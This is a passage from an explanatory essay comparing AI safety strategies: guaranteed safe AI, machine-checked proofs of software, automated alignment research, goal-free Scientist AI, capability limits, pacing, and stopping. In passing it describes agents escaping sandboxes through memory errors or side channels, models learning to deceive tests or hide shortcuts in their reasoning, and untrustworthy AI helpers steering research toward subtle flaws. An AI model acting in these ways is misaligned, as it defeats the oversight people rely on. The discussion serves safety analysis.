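| Invent new methods | The old ones fail at something necessary, and a replacement exists that people can find in time |
| Learn by building | Early failures are survivable, and their lessons still apply to much more capable systems |
| Stop building | Continuing is likely to bring disaster before the methods arrive, and people can enforce a stop |

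The case for new methods is strongest where the old ones need a specification or a measurement that nobody can supply. But a method that is needed may not exist yet, just as Europeans needed a treatment for plague for centuries before anyone had antibiotics. So each of the several candidates has to be judged on its merits.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would prove what an AI can do to the world, or at least put a mathematical bound on it, instead of relying on tests. The approach requires three components.

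An AI that controls an insulin pump is a simple example. The *world model* is a set of equations for how a dose changes the patient's blood sugar, with ranges for uncertain quantities such as the size of the next meal. The *safety specification* might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any week to stay below one in a million. The *verifier* checks each dose the AI proposes and approves it only with a proof that the specification holds for everything the world model allows. Otherwise, a simple backup program chooses the dose.

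The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to understand the AI, which can be a neural network of any size, because the proof concerns only the dose. But if the equations leave out how a long run affects blood sugar, the patient could collapse after one even though the proof is valid.

This is roughly why Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of their eight steps, though they acknowledge that the others may be implicit. A proof without requirements validation would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS mostly behaved as specified.

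Even so, machine learning damages verification more than any other step, so a method that restored it would be valuable. But the method is harder to apply to tasks more complex than controlling an insulin pump. If a superintelligence advises a government, the world model has to predict how ministers, voters, companies and other AIs will react, and the specification has to define harm in terms that a verifier can compute. Nobody knows how to write such a model or specification. An AI could write them, but then people would have to judge whether its model of the world was right, and that may be as hard as judging the advice itself.

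### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification, the part of this programme that uses mathematical proofs to check software, has advanced very quickly. These proofs used to be so laborious that few people attempted them; the one for the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

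The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to crash it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines, and a computer checked them all. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, a proof took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

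A fuzz test might try billions of inputs. The proof covers every possible input of 64 megabytes, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits. Unsurprisingly, then, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

The guarantees have clearly stated limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 test entry points and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The program is guaranteed to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

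All of this can be written in mathematics because it happens inside a computer. People designed the processor, so they can check their mathematical model of it against the manual. "Exits normally" also has an exact meaning, but "doesn't cause a famine" refers to farms, prices and governments, which have no manual. The software that runs a language model is also a program, so Claude might one day prove that it never crashes, but the language model could still recommend a lethal dose of a medicine without breaking that guarantee.

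Proofs of this kind are more immediately useful for the software that confines an AI. If an agent can't exploit a memory error in its sandbox, it has one less way to escape. In 2026, though, testers at AISI left a model's internet access on, and OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that the company had provided. A proof that the software had no memory errors would not have blocked either route.

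The project also shows how people can use work by an AI they don't trust. It doesn't matter whether Claude was honest or careful when it wrote those 180 million lines, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. People still have to trust the checker, the model of the processor and the specification, but these are all far shorter than the proofs. The same arrangement would be very useful in safety research.

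### AI that does alignment research

If new methods are needed and people are slow to find them, AI could search for them. There is now some evidence about how well this works.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

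That is an impressive result, and it depended on the problem being measurable. The agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. But a method can also lower a score for deception by teaching the model to deceive in ways the test doesn't catch. Something similar happened by accident in Google's training run, when a penalty on a model's written reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less. There is no score for the failure that matters most in a superintelligence, which is hidden aims that appear only when it has power.

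When there is no score for an idea, somebody has to judge it before anyone knows whether it works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this judgment by asking models to choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance in a rerun and Astra scored below chance.

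The test had only 92 pairs, so 60% is about 55 correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The older model may therefore just have been lucky, and the newer ones may be no worse at judging proposals. The results do suggest that models became much better at many other things without becoming noticeably better at this. The human figure isn't reassuring either, because the labels record what experts think of a proposal, and people would still disagree with almost a quarter of the labels.

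Weak judgement becomes a bigger problem when ideas are easy to generate. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and reviewers classify each one correctly 77% of the time. The reviewers will accept about 8 good proposals and 228 bad ones. If they are right only 60% of the time, they will accept 6 good ones and 396 bad ones. These figures are invented, and choosing between two proposals is a different task from accepting or rejecting one. But the example shows why an experiment that can tell good methods from bad is more useful than another thousand ideas.

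OpenAI's division of labour reflects this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting. OpenAI said people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, that the helper would already have to be very capable and very well aligned, is strongest for work that can't be checked. An untrustworthy helper could propose a training method with a subtle flaw, or steer people away from the research that would expose it, and a reviewer who is right 77% of the time wouldn't reliably notice. The objection is much weaker for proofs, bug reports and experiments that other people can repeat. Helpers might also make more of the work checkable, for instance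 by inventing better tests, though someone would have to check those tests too.

### An AI without goals

Another approach is to build a system that has no reason to misbehave. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. It has two parts, neither of which is meant to have goals of its own. One produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other uses those theories to answer questions.

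The system is meant to consider all its plausible theories together instead of relying on the best one. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a theory that implies a new drug is harmless, and 10% to a theory that implies the drug kills one patient in five. If it relied on the likelier theory, it would call the drug safe, but the average of the two, weighted by probability, is a 2% risk of death, which is enough to stop the trial.

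Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI to help human scientists, research safer designs for superintelligence, and guard against harmful actions by AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The threshold would have to be very low. If agents take a million actions a day, each with a risk just under one in a million, the chance that at least one causes serious harm that day is about 63%. A much lower threshold would depend on estimates of very small probabilities, which are hard to confirm.

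A system without goals can also acquire some from its users. Somebody could ask it which letter to a minister would be most likely to get a law repealed, send the letter, and ask what to do next. A few lines of software that carry out the answers would turn the system into an agent. The design would still be useful, because a person would have chosen the goals and could inspect them, but it is safe only together with rules about how people use it. Nobody yet knows whether training a very capable predictor would leave it without aims of its own.

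The design also has the commercial problem that Dung and Mai noted. Customers want AI that gets things done.

### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal's two principles. The first is that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

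OpenAI's reason for a limit goes beyond the usual worry about alignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage to the effect that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared human values perfectly. If that is right, there would be a reason for a limit even if alignment succeeded completely.

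Safety engineers have long used a similar idea, so the new part would be the gauge. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "viability domain" for a range of operation within which a system remains safe, and a nuclear plant's protection system enforces one.

OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then:

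perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is the best guide to overall progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, although competitors can use them to judge its progress.

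Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, provided that developers use the same text and none of them has trained on it. But it has a serious drawback as a gauge for this limit, because a score better than a human's doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at anything else. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at the task than even fairly small models of the time, which were nowhere near superintelligent. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns when developers later train it to carry out tasks, or what goals it has.

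OpenAI seems to recognise part of this, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That criterion is closer to the danger, and OpenAI reported a decline on it with GPT-6 Astra. As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

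### Would the methods come in time?

Suppose that researchers find an adequate method at an average rate of a per year and that developers reach a dangerous superintelligence at a rate of b per year. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that the method comes first is:

a / (a + b)

With rates of 5% for the method and 20% for the superintelligence, the chance that the method comes first is 20%. Doubling the rate of safety research or halving the rate of capability research raises it to 33%. If AI assistants speed up both kinds of research fivefold, the chance stays at 20%, though the outcome comes sooner. Nobody knows the real rates, but under this formula AI assistants improve the odds only if they speed up safety research more than capability research. The evidence so far is that AI is best at work that can be clearly scored, and capability research involves more of it.

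In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace.

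Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are very large, and building it safely is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the third reason more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls the underlying view a theory of "operational excellence", in which competent work and moderate caution reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks the industry's best practice is still far from adequate for superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's remark that the size of the risk depends on people's choices would be true even if good choices could only reduce the risk from 50%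 to 10%.

### The case for stopping

Soares and Yudkowsky think that developers don't understand AI well enough to succeed on the first critical try, and that nobody can say when they will. If so, developers should wait for that understanding before building superintelligence. Stopping development sets b to zero in the formula, so researchers would find a method before anyone builds superintelligence, however slowly they work, as long as a method exists and the stop lasts.

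Biologists had no safety playbook when they began combining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments of this kind, and laboratories around the world largely complied. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued a first set of guidelines in June 1976, about two years after the request. The guidelines combined an existing method, the sealed laboratories used in research on dangerous germs, with a new one, a strain of bacteria deliberately weakened so that it could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

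The biologists had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, governments paid for most of it, and anyone could test whether the weakened bacteria survived outside. A halt to superintelligence development would have to restrain rich companies and rival governments, probably by capping the computation used in a training run and tracking the chips. It would also need a condition for ending. "When a science exists" is too vague for a treaty, and a halt with no stated end would be harder to agree on and to maintain.

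Another objection is that researchers might be able to learn how to control more capable models only by building and studying them, in which case stopping capability research would nearly stop progress on control too. OpenAI takes a similar view, saying that safety work requires testing systems in the real world. This was a good argument against stopping in 2015, when there was little to study. It is less persuasive now, because researchers could spend years studying existing models whose behaviour they can't explain.

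Delay could also cause deaths by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Preventing half of all deaths is a generous assumption, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. By this calculation, a small reduction in risk would justify a year's delay for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20%, but even eliminating the risk would not justify it for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

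### Can safety work make things worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, reach a stranger conclusion from similar fears. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

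For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument has four premises:

1. A failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, in expectation, when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to aircraft maintenance checklists or clean surgical instruments, because those don't lead to ever more dangerous aircraft or scalpels.

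Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. In one, an optimist denies the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. Using AI's growing abilities for protection might keep safety and danger in balance, but if the balance fluctuates, a single moment when danger outweighs safety is enough for disaster.

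Another proposal might be mitigation, the equivalent of a net under the climber. They accept that this can help, but point out that it may also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until failure, so that a failure in year 5 does 25 units. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average is still year 5, but the expected damage rises to 34. The arithmetic is right, but they give no evidence that mitigation spreads failures out in this way.

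The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that later failures count as well as the first. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it also saves 2,000 lives. They agree that saving the village is right in that case, but answer that nobody can be so sure of the later AI disasters, and that losing the village might prompt the town to defend itself.

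Their argument therefore depends more on whether an early failure would prevent a later one than on whether failure is certain. If a disaster that killed 10,000 people ended AI development for good, it would do less expected harm than safety work that led to a superintelligence with a 1% chance of killing eight billion. But if companies resumed work after a few months, the disaster would have done little to prevent a later one.

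The record is mixed. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after Three Mile Island, although orders had already been falling. OpenAI's pauses after its incidents in 2026 lasted about two weeks each. Those incidents killed nobody, and a catastrophe would presumably have a larger effect. But it would be irresponsible to plan on a catastrophe.

The comparison with chalk also doesn't fit all safety work. It fits fairly well for training that makes a model more obliging, because that helps a company sell the model and build the next one. A test that shows a model to be dangerous does the opposite if somebody acts on it, because it is a reason to pull back. In the story, the onlooker can only hand over the chalk or refuse, but another option would be to persuade the climber to stop at four feet. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on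 hardware as possible consequences of their argument.
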